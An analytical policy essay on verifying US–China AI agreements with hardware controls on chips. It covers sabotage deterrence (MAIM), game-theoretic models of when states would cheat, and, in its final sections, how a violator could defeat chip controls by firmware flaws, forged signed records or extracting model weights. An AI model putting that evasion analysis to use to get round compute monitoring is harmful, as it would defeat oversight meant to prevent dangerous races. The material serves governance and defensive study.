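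A leader would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee if it could make one believable, because a balance-of-power guarantee would require it to give up its lead. The problem for a laggard is that it would have to accept the sovereignty guarantee now, when the two sides can discuss only the technologies they foresee. By the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the leader would be far richer and more advanced, and the laggard would have little to bargain with except its nuclear weapons. The laggard therefore has reason to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while its economy and armed forces still give it bargaining power. This is another case of Fearon's commitment problem, in which technology causes the shift in power.

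China is currently behind the United States and would stay behind if both countries merely slowed down, so it may not want a general slowdown. A cap set above China's level and close to America's would suit it better, because it would constrain only the United States until China caught up. Shared access would suit China better still. The United States has the opposite interests, so even with perfect verification the two countries would disagree about which limits to verify.

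### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could restrain each other without an agreement. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of "mutual assured destruction". In their account, if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project because its success would be too dangerous for them to allow. Knowing this, no state tries. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the great powers were already in roughly this position, and that they should make it safer by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centers away from cities.

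Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the nuclear comparison in a reply that year. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, based on its estimate of how far a rival's research has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, calls this an observability problem. A state may miss a breakthrough made with few chips, or mistake a routine expansion for a bid for dominance and start a needless conflict. Sabotage might also delay a developer by only a few months if it has backed up its model and can rent other chips. The victim could retaliate, and a government that expected sabotage would have a strong incentive to hide its projects and finish them quickly.

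Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have defended deterrence as the best option. A threat can deter without being certain to succeed, since a government planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers would take seriously even a moderate risk of losing them. This is a better answer to doubts about whether sabotage would work than to the worry about false alarms.

Verified limits could reduce false alarms. If two states had agreed on a cap, each would know what counted as a provocation, such as a total above the cap or a refusal to supply signed records. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems might one day carry out inspections without revealing the secrets they examined. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto over compute as related to MAIM but less destructive. It would rest on the same threat of stopping a rival's project, but a government that withheld a licence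 by mistake could issue it the next day, whereas it could not undo the bombing of a data center.

### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation that has long been sceptical of arms control. Their main objection is that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and AI is not a weapon. It is a general-purpose capability, like industry itself. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference in the inventory. Countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which, they argue, can be inspected or capped. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic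 model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

Supporters of verification can reply that an agreement would count chips, or the operations they perform, rather than AI itself, and computing time is one of the few things on that list that a meter could measure. The meters still need development, but so did the seismometers that made it possible to monitor nuclear tests. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny rivals the same hardware, including rented access and "the chips already in the wild", which would also require finding and counting chips. They cite smuggling through Singapore as evidence that controls leak. A leak does more harm to an agreement than to an export policy, because export controls that stop most chips still slow a rival down, while an agreement can collapse if one side merely suspects that the other has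 a hidden stockpile.

The reply is weaker on model weights and talent, which hardware controls on chips cannot measure. A cap on compute would also restrict civilian work, which a cap on missiles does not, because hospitals, banks and software companies use the same data centers. The case for a cap depends on showing that the gain in security is worth the lost growth, which no one has done convincingly.

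Dodge and Hochberg's second argument is that they expect China to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China has a clear interest in slowing everyone else because it is behind. If they are right about the courts, that is a reason to want rules enforced by chips in both countries, which would not depend on judges in either. Supporters of hardware controls do not ask anyone to trust an unverified treaty.

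Their historical examples are harder to answer. Between the world wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Better evidence would not have helped, because they lacked the will to act on what they had. An AI agreement that relied only on verification would have the same weakness. Chips that block forbidden work would reduce it, but if a state openly built its own unrestricted chips, others would still need to be willing to respond.

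Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny China and its allies as much capability as possible and go as quickly as it can. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key parts of the supply chain will last five to ten years. Beijing could also decide to go as quickly as it can, and both countries would then be in the race that verified limits are meant to prevent.

### What governments and AI companies want

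No agreement or prominent proposal of 2026 commits a state to hardware verification. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they have not agreed on any limit that chips could be used to verify.

China announced a bilateral AI dialogue after the Beijing summit in May, but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first round took place in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

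Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, where they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel could still help in a crisis. If an AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that no one had ordered it, though Beijing might not believe this. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also asked how the two governments would define an incident and who would answer at each end.

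Trump had ruled out a slowdown before Xi arrived. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.) A few weeks earlier, he had asked American companies not to slow down because he wanted to stay ahead of China.

The November meetings went slightly further. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Back in Washington the next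 day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

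Bessent also disclosed that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Aarne and Petrie have suggested that flexHEGs might do some of this monitoring by proving that a drone is configured to require a human decision. But they do not know how to write such a rule so that a device could check it without exposing the rest of the weapon's design, or how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip once a war began.

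The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described the likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Negotiators would discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents each side must report and how soon, and how to involve more countries. Agreed definitions of a serious risk would be useful groundwork for a treaty, but the post does not mention chips or verification. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

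In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham's government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could one day include checks on chips, but the plan is for shared principles, and no state has yet signed it.

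Leaders of some American AI companies want more restraint than their president does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law that would require frontier developers to conduct risk assessments and undergo outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Washington could enforce such a law at home with records and inspectors, but Beijing would have to take its word that the law was working. Chips could help prove compliance with a waiting period, since signed records could show that a particular model had done no research work before a given date.

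Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred civil aviation's model of safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. They did not speak for the government, but their views fit the agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described. Those views suggest that an agreement on incidents or on particular kinds of system would be easier to reach than a cap on training.

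The proposal closest to hardware verification comes from outside government. In July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counts more than 1,300 signatories. It recommends that Washington use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means together. The two governments could start this work without first agreeing to slow down, which is important because the hardware a treaty would need is still years from use.

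## When breaking an agreement would pay

Even under an agreement that hardware could verify, the United States or China might decide to cheat. Aarne and Petrie built a simple mathematical model of that decision. Using numbers they chose, they concluded that an agreement could hold even if governments saw only a 10 percent chance that a race would end in catastrophe. The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win and how sure it is that its rival isn't already cheating.

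### The two-player model

Two states or blocs have an agreement. Each chooses whether to keep it or to defect by cheating in secret. Once a state discovers that the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race without restrictions. One wins and dominates the other, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that ruins both, such as a major war or a loss of control over AI.

Aarne and Petrie value each outcome relative to keeping the agreement, which is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth W, and losing one or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is d. If it doesn't, the first state to defect wins with probability p. A rival that noticed the cheating at once would be barely behind, so p would be close to 0.5. Better monitoring keeps p low by shortening the head start, while an exploit that freed only one side's chips from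 the controls would raise it.

A defector gets W only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has probability 1 − d, and if it then comes first, which has probability p. Cheating is therefore worth W(1 − d)p on average, and neither side gains from it as long as

W(1 − d)p < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating is worth 1.35p, so the agreement is stable if p is below 0.74. A government would need odds of about three to one in its favour for cheating to make sense. Aarne and Petrie think hardware-based verification could plausibly detect cheating soon enough to make such odds very unlikely.

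### How much a government wants to win

The result is very sensitive to W. If W is 2, p must stay below 0.56, and almost any head start makes cheating worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their quantity would have a W between 2 and 10, depending on its share under the agreement. One that cared only about keeping what it had would have a W near 1. For two equal rivals, W = 2 means taking over the other's share is worth as much as keeping one's own, and W = 1.5 means it is worth half as much.

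If W is high enough, verification doesn't matter. When both sides race from the start with equal chances, each can expect W(1 − d)/2. At d = 0.1 this exceeds 1 once W is above about 2.2, so both governments would rather race than have the agreement at all. Most of the range from 2 to 10 is above that threshold. The case for stability therefore assumes that governments want dominance only moderately. Qian's finding that US policy implied that a larger lead was always better is some evidence against this assumption.

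The evidence for d comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10 percent because the survey question allowed for the possibility that states might cooperate, and because a race could also cause lesser disasters, such as a great-power war. They add that governments that saw little danger would probably not be negotiating. Using d = 0.05 instead of 0.10 lowers the limit on p only from 0.74 to 0.70, so an error in d matters less here than an error in W.

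### When the danger alone is enough

A high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a state that was certain to win. Setting p = 1 in the stability condition gives W(1 − d) < 1, or

d > 1 − 1/W

For W = 1.5, the risk d must exceed one third, and for W = 3 it must exceed two thirds. Aarne and Petrie's paper mistakenly prints this condition as d > 1/W, which matches the correct one only at W = 2, where both give one half. The printed condition is too strict when W is below 2 and too lenient when W is above 2. With W = 3 and d = 0.4, for example, it implies that no one would defect, yet a state sure of winning would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 by defecting. The error does not affect the 0.74 threshold.

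Even the corrected condition is too reassuring, because it treats the risk d as fixed. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a defector with a large lead could give up some of it to improve safety. With W = 1.5 and d = 0.4, everyone should be deterred. But if a defector with a 95 percent chance of winning could halve the risk to 0.2 by slowing down a little, cheating would be worth 1.14.

The type of agreement also affects d. If a verification-only agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use their chips for forbidden methods. Aarne and Petrie point out that the resulting race could be extremely dangerous, and that this prospect might help keep the agreement in place.

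### Whether the leader would join

A state leading the race makes nearly the same comparison when deciding whether to sign, but it has a high chance of winning without cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. With W = 1.5, racing is worth 1.2(1 − d) to that state, so joining is better only if d exceeds about 0.17. At the 10 percent risk they use elsewhere, racing is worth 1.08, and the state would stay out.

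They propose that the laggard could win the leader over with concessions. They do not calculate how large the concessions would need to be, but their model implies that the laggard would still gain from an agreement after making them. Without an agreement, the laggard would have a 20 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.27. If the leader received the full value of what the laggard gave up, a concession of just over 0.08 would persuade the leader to agree and leave the laggard with almost 0.92.

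However, the leader might sign and then cheat. If a secret head start raised the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating would be worth about 1.22 to it, so the concession would have to be nearly three times as large. The laggard would then value the agreement at 0.78, and its own limit on p would fall from 0.74 to 0.58. A laggard that caught up under the agreement might reach that limit.

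*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes conditions in which a leader would slow down without any concession. In its model, two developers choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Whenever the leader gets ahead of the safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits. A leader in that position may stop and let its rival catch up, because the rival will then have the same reason to stay within safe limits. But if the leader expects the rival to keep racing, pausing only gives away its lead. In one example, a leader that slowed down until its rival caught up earned about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. The developers in the model are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

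The laggard may also be the one that refuses to pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and vary the gap between the two states. They find that for some gaps the leader would pause, since it is likely to win anyway and fears disaster, but the laggard would race because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. States that are almost level are the most likely to race, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide which one wins. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, p may be high when rivals are close.

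### Losing is not the same as catastrophe

Aarne and Petrie give defeat and catastrophe the same value of 0. They admit that this is unrealistic, since a government would presumably rather be dominated by a rival than see everyone destroyed. Giving the two outcomes different values can make an agreement either weaker or stronger.

If losing is worth L, cheating is worth (1 − d)[Wp + L(1 − p)]. Aarne and Petrie do not calculate this case. With W = 1.5, d = 0.1 and L = 0.3, the limit on p falls from 0.74 to about 0.68 because losing is less bad. With W = 2 and the same d and L, even an equal race (p = 0.5) would be worth slightly more than the agreement.

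Catastrophe could also be much worse than 0. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a state that builds superintelligence alone is sure to get there first. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, both measured from the situation in which nobody builds, the state should hold back when

d > 1/(1 + k)

A 10 percent risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Aarne and Petrie's model is the special case of this rule where p = 1. With W = 1.5, winning adds 0.5 and catastrophe takes away 1, so k is 2 and the required risk is again one third. Nobody can measure k, and much of the disagreement about whether an AI race can be stopped may be about its value.

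Making both changes at once, so that losing is worth 0.3 and catastrophe −1, raises the limit on p only slightly, from the original 0.74 to about 0.77.

The reason losing is bearable also matters. In the calculation above, the loser did better while the winner still received the full 1.5. If the winner had to give 0.3 to the loser, winning would be worth only 1.2 and the limit on p would rise to 0.90. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) recommends treaty clauses that share the gains from advanced AI for much the same reason. But the winner might refuse to share, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

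### Fear that the rival is already cheating

The stability condition assumes that each state believes the other is complying, but a government can rarely be certain of that. The following calculation, which is not in Aarne and Petrie's paper, adds this uncertainty to their model. It keeps W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, and assumes that each side wins half the time if both defect.

| This state | Its rival | Value to this state | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.55 |
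|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects | Keeps | W(1 − d)p | 0.945 | 0.743 |
| Keeps | Defects | W(1 − d)(1 − p) | 0.405 | 0.608 |
| Defects | Defects | W(1 − d)/2 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The agreement is stable at both values of p, because a state that trusts its rival does better by keeping it. At p = 0.7, however, defecting against an honest rival costs only 0.055, whereas failing to defect against a cheat costs 0.27. Defection becomes the better choice once the government thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that its rival is already cheating. At p = 0.55, an unnecessary defection costs far more and a late one far less, so the suspicion would have to exceed 79 percent. In general, the most suspicion a state can tolerate is

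s = [1 − W(1 − d)p] / [1 − W(1 − d)/2]

With these numbers, each percentage point increase in p reduces s by about four points. A government that had no idea whether its rival was complying, and so put the chance at one half, would keep the agreement only if p were below 0.62.

A false alarm could easily push suspicion past 17 percent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other side is cheating, and its monitors raise an alarm in 90 percent of cases with cheating and 10 percent of cases without. One alarm raises its estimate to 32 percent. At that level, the government should defect if p = 0.7 and investigate if p = 0.55. Suspicion can also grow without an alarm. If each side sees a 10 percent chance that the other would cheat in any case, and a 10 percent chance that it will defect out of fear if it wouldn't, the total is 19 percent, which gives both a reason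 to defect although neither wanted to.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit, so each goes after the stag only if confident that the other will too. There are two equilibria, or outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing course alone: both keep the agreement, or both race. If the stability condition holds, the better equilibrium exists, but frightened governments might not stay in it.

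The danger of catastrophe does not bring them back, because in the last two rows of the table the factor (1 − d) multiplies both values and so does not affect which is larger. Tan finds the same thing in a model of two states deciding when to deploy advanced AI. A catastrophe would hurt both states equally, whichever deployed first, so its size does not affect how a state compares the two roles. Tan concludes that even an enormous shared risk would not slow a race already under way. This assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that waiting does not make the rival's system safer. The risk does matter before the race starts, when restraint by one side can still lead the other to hold back.

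Tan therefore expects verification to work better early than late. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from a decisive system, a state has time for safety work. Once they confirm that the rival is about to succeed, a state that is behind has reason to deploy an unsafe system first.

More timely information can cause trouble for another reason. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two developers who could each stop for good. Each learns of the other's decision only after a delay, and each fears that the other is a type that never stops. With very little trust, both keep racing, and with enough trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At trust levels between these, faster monitoring can hurt before it helps. In the paper's main example, disaster is so likely that even about an 8 percent chance of facing a rational rival can support restraint. If the model's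 rates are annual, the two can agree to stop on the same day when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news arrives faster than that, stopping first becomes safe. Frequent signed reports from chips would be fast enough to make stopping first safe, but replacing very slow inspections with moderately slow ones might not help.

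### Repeated decisions

In Aarne and Petrie's model, states choose once whether to comply, whereas real governments would reconsider every year or after every intelligence briefing. Repeated choices often support cooperation because a state that cheats loses the agreement's future benefits. Cooperation is harder to sustain in AI if one breakthrough could end the competition.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this possibility in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, the breakthrough is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most or all economically or militarily important work. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates by neglecting safety, both lose c. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance x, less than one half, of getting there first.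 Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Otherwise they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the RAND report.) Accelerating gains a country 16 and costs it 10, so both countries accelerate if the game is played once. Now suppose the game repeats, and each country accelerates permanently once it sees the other do so. Ignoring any profits made along the way, a secret head start helps only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected gain is 1.6, which is less than the cost of 10, and the agreement holds.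 If the chance is 70 percent, the expected gain is 11.2, which exceeds the cost, and the agreement fails. Repetition therefore helps only while countries can detect acceleration quickly relative to the time left before AGI, so an agreement that held for years could fail as AGI came near.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long racing can go undetected before restraint breaks down. When the risk from racing is low, restraint fails however quickly racing is detected, because both developers would rather race. When the risk is very high, restraint survives even long delays in detection. Between these extremes there is a maximum delay, which can vary widely. Suppose that racing raises a developer's profits by about 20 percent a year, equally fast progress by its rival lowers them by about 10 percent, and safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out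 race. If the annual risk of disaster is constant once capabilities outrun safety, their formulas put the middle range between 5 and 10 percent. With a discount rate of 15 percent, restraint can survive about two years of secret racing at a 6 percent annual risk and about eight years at 8 percent. These inputs are invented, and faster growth in profits would raise the risk needed for restraint, but they illustrate how much the speed at which inspectors must detect racing depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be.

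Repeated interaction can also make a rivalry less stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but they sabotage each other instead. Adding repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable, though accumulating dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

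### Small breaches, unequal fears and changes of government

Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement collapses as soon as either side detects a breach, but they recognise that real breaches would range from refusing an inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data center. A threat to end the agreement over a small breach is hard to believe. Suppose, with W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, that a minor violation gives the cheat a 55 percent chance of winning any later race. Ending the agreement would be worth 0.61 to the victim and keeping it would be worth 1, so the victim overlooks the violation. After five such violations the cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning and would gain by openly breaking the agreement. An agreement would therefore need smaller penalties that the victim would be willing to impose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive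 inspections for a time to rebuild trust, though the discovery of one secret site would leave everyone wondering whether there were others.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk, d. With W = 1.5, a government that puts d at 5 percent would cheat if p exceeded 0.70, whereas one that puts it at 30 percent would cheat only if p exceeded 0.95. The agreement's stability therefore depends on the less worried government. But greater worry can also weaken restraint. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason to lead that a government has if it thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. If catastrophe would be a loss of 10, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1, and the rival's project seems five percentage points more likely to cause it, winning is worth an extra 0.5. That is as much as the whole gain from winning in Aarne and Petrie's main example.

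Finally, preferences differ within a state and change over time. A leader may gain politically from a breakthrough while the public bears most of the risk, and companies may lobby for looser limits. Elections and successions can also change W suddenly. Suppose a government with W = 1.5 signs an agreement when p is 0.6. It has no reason to cheat, since cheating is worth only 0.81. If its successor has W = 2, cheating is worth 1.08, and the agreement fails even though the hardware, the rival and the danger are unchanged. At p = 0.55, cheating would be worth 0.99 to the successor, just low enough for it to keep the agreement.

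## What happens if one side defeats the controls

If a state secretly defeats the controls on its own chips, its head start depends on how many chips it frees and how long its rival takes to notice and respond. The response will be much slower if the controls still restrict the rival's own chips. An agreement with stricter controls can therefore be more dangerous if one side defeats them.

### One chip at a time or all at once

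An attacker who removes the controls by physical tampering has to repeat the work on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers may train a model on more than 100,000 chips. If a government had 50 skilled teams and each needed one working day per chip, removing the controls from 100,000 chips would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years. The chips would be obsolete long before then. Ansari thinks that altering thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state with specialised laboratories.

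A flaw in shared software, firmware or chip design is different because every device of the same type has it. Once an attacker can reliably exploit the flaw, freeing the last chip takes little more effort than freeing the first. Aarne and Petrie think such a flaw is hard to rule out in a flexHEG and could very quickly give one state a massive advantage. Extra copies of a safeguard don't help if they all contain the same mistake. In Petrie's embedded off-switches, for example, an error in the logic of one security block would be repeated in all the thousands of blocks on the chip.

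A state could also compromise chips before anyone installs them. A weakness inserted during design, fabrication or packaging affects a whole production run, and Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than tampering with finished chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips are becoming more complex, which makes hidden additions harder for inspectors to find. This complexity also makes it harder for attackers to find the security features they want to disable.

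### How many chips a violator needs

Aarne and Petrie observe that the number of chips a violator must compromise depends on its aim. Training a forbidden model takes many. A few are enough to fine-tune a finished model in a forbidden way or run it without its safeguards, though doing either on a large scale takes more. Extracting a model from the protected system may take only one, because encryption protects a model only if every device that can decrypt it is secure.

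An attacker who breaks into one device can also compromise data from others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way for flexHEGs to form an encrypted cluster. Each device holds the keys to the data that other devices send it, so an attacker who controlled one device could read that data or forge more of it. Occasional extra signatures would make forgery harder but would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

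These differences affect how well inspections work. Suppose a state has tampered with some of its 100,000 declared chips, and inspectors examine 1,000 chips at random and always recognise tampering.

| Violator's aim | Chips tampered with (illustrative) | Chance that inspectors find none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Train a forbidden model | 1,000 | 0.004 percent |
| Run or fine-tune a model against the rules | 10 | 90 percent |
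| Extract a model | 1 | 99 percent |

Even if the inspectors overlooked half of the tampered chips they examined, someone who had tampered with 1,000 chips would escape detection less than 1 percent of the time. Random inspections are therefore very good at exposing a training cluster whose controls someone has disabled by hand, but they are nearly useless against the theft of a model. They would also miss a firmware exploit, which can leave every enclosure intact.

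Theft of model weights is also the hardest breach to reverse. Once a state has extracted the weights, it can copy them to any suitable hardware, so repairing the flaw afterwards does not recover them. A state that has trained a forbidden model on compromised chips, by contrast, may need those chips to keep using it.

### One exploit under two agreements

Suppose two equally advanced states have agreed not to train models above a certain size, and one of them secretly finds a flaw that affects all its chips.

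Under a verification-only agreement, the chips record training but don't prevent it, so the violator needs an exploit only to forge the signed records that would expose its training. Its rival sees clean records and keeps to the limit until other evidence, such as a data center's power use or a defector's account, reveals the project. The rival can then start its own forbidden training almost at once, since its chips don't prevent it either, and the violator's lead is roughly the time it went undetected.

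Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the exploit also removes the block on the violator's chips. When the rival finds out, its own chips still will not run the forbidden training. The rival can look for its own exploit, manufacture unrestricted chips, or ask the approvers to change the rules, though the violator may be able to prevent the change if it is an approver. Any of these could take months or years.

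The table compares the two cases, using the two rates of progress from the earlier example of a country with a six-month lead. It assumes that the rival takes one month to discover the breach and, under enforced rules, nine more to free its chips. It also assumes that the rival makes no progress until it can respond.

| | Verification-only agreement | Rule-enforcing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Violator's lead | 1 month | 10 months |
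| Violator's advantage if capability doubles every six months | 1.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Violator's advantage if capability doubles every six weeks | 1.7 times | About 150 times |

A one-sided failure is dangerous because a rival that can't catch up within the rules, and can't quickly escape them, may turn to sabotage or attack while it still has the means. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make rule-enforcing agreements unacceptable to many important states.

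Detection might also take longer under enforced rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that once such a system was mature, most AI compute might need little tracking or inspection, because the chips would prevent violations. Less monitoring would make the agreement cheaper and less intrusive, but would also remove some of the evidence that could reveal an exploit. In the example above, a state that took six months to notice the exploit would be 15 months behind by the time it had freed its chips.

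A verification-only agreement allows a faster response, but it could also collapse quickly. Aarne and Petrie call both states' stocks of unrestricted chips a "compute overhang" and warn that the agreement could suddenly give way to an extremely rapid race. This danger grows as the stocks do. If each state's stock doubles every year under a fixed cap on training runs, then after three years each could put eight times as much compute into a single run as it could when it signed.

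Enforcement is the better protection, however, if the violator has to tamper with its chips by hand. The 50 teams in the earlier example would free about 1,000 chips in a month of 20 working days. Under enforced rules, the violator could use only those 1,000 for forbidden training, whereas under a verification-only agreement it could use all 100,000 as soon as it decided to cheat. Because verification is still safer against a shared flaw, a government choosing between the two has to judge whether that or slow tampering is more likely.

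### Why Aarne and Petrie prefer verification

Aarne and Petrie compare the agreements by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning a race. They conclude that verification would probably increase it less, because the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it discovers the breach. They prefer verification only if the agreement removes the dangers that motivated it for as long as the verification works. Quick retaliation is a poor substitute if promises backed by records are not enough to prevent dangerous training.

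Enforcement has one clear advantage even in their account. A state whose chips enforce common rules cannot leave the agreement overnight, because it cannot rewrite the rules alone. It would have to build up a new stock of unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react. Under a verification-only agreement, a new government that values winning more than its predecessor did could stop complying in a day. Changes of government are certain, while a catastrophic shared flaw is only possible, so the case for verification depends on the flaw being both plausible and much more damaging than a sudden withdrawal.

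Aarne and Petrie also allow an exception for cases where breaking the rules on a large scale for a very short time could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage. A verification-only agreement would then be unstable, because retaliation would come too late. A desperate state might even attempt this knowing that it could end in disaster. In that case it would be better for the chips to block the attempt. But if monitoring is close to real time, the violator would have to finish within hours, and in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find this particularly plausible.

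A breach may not have to become decisive within hours to succeed. A monitor can raise an alarm within minutes, but ministers still have to decide whether it is genuine and what to do. If they take two weeks, a breach that becomes decisive in ten days succeeds despite immediate detection. For the controls to work, the breakout time, meaning the time a breach takes to become decisive, has to be longer than detection, decision and response combined.

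A mixed agreement would reduce some of these problems. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block the training of a few especially dangerous kinds of model, while developers would share verified test results for other powerful models. An exploit would let the violator escape only a few prohibitions, though probably the ones most worth breaking.

States could also limit the damage by giving each member a public way to lift the rules on its own chips after, say, 30 days' notice. In the earlier example, the rival would then be two months behind instead of ten. But any member could leave after the notice period without needing an exploit, so the agreement would constrain its members only slightly more than a verification-only agreement would.

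### Suspected flaws and public disclosure

A flaw in the controls can undermine an agreement even if nobody exploits it. No state can prove that it has no secret exploit. If one side learns of a weakness in the shared design, it has to consider that the other may have known about it for years. It may also hesitate to report the weakness, because reporting it would show the rival how to bypass the controls on its own chips and give up an advantage that might be useful later.

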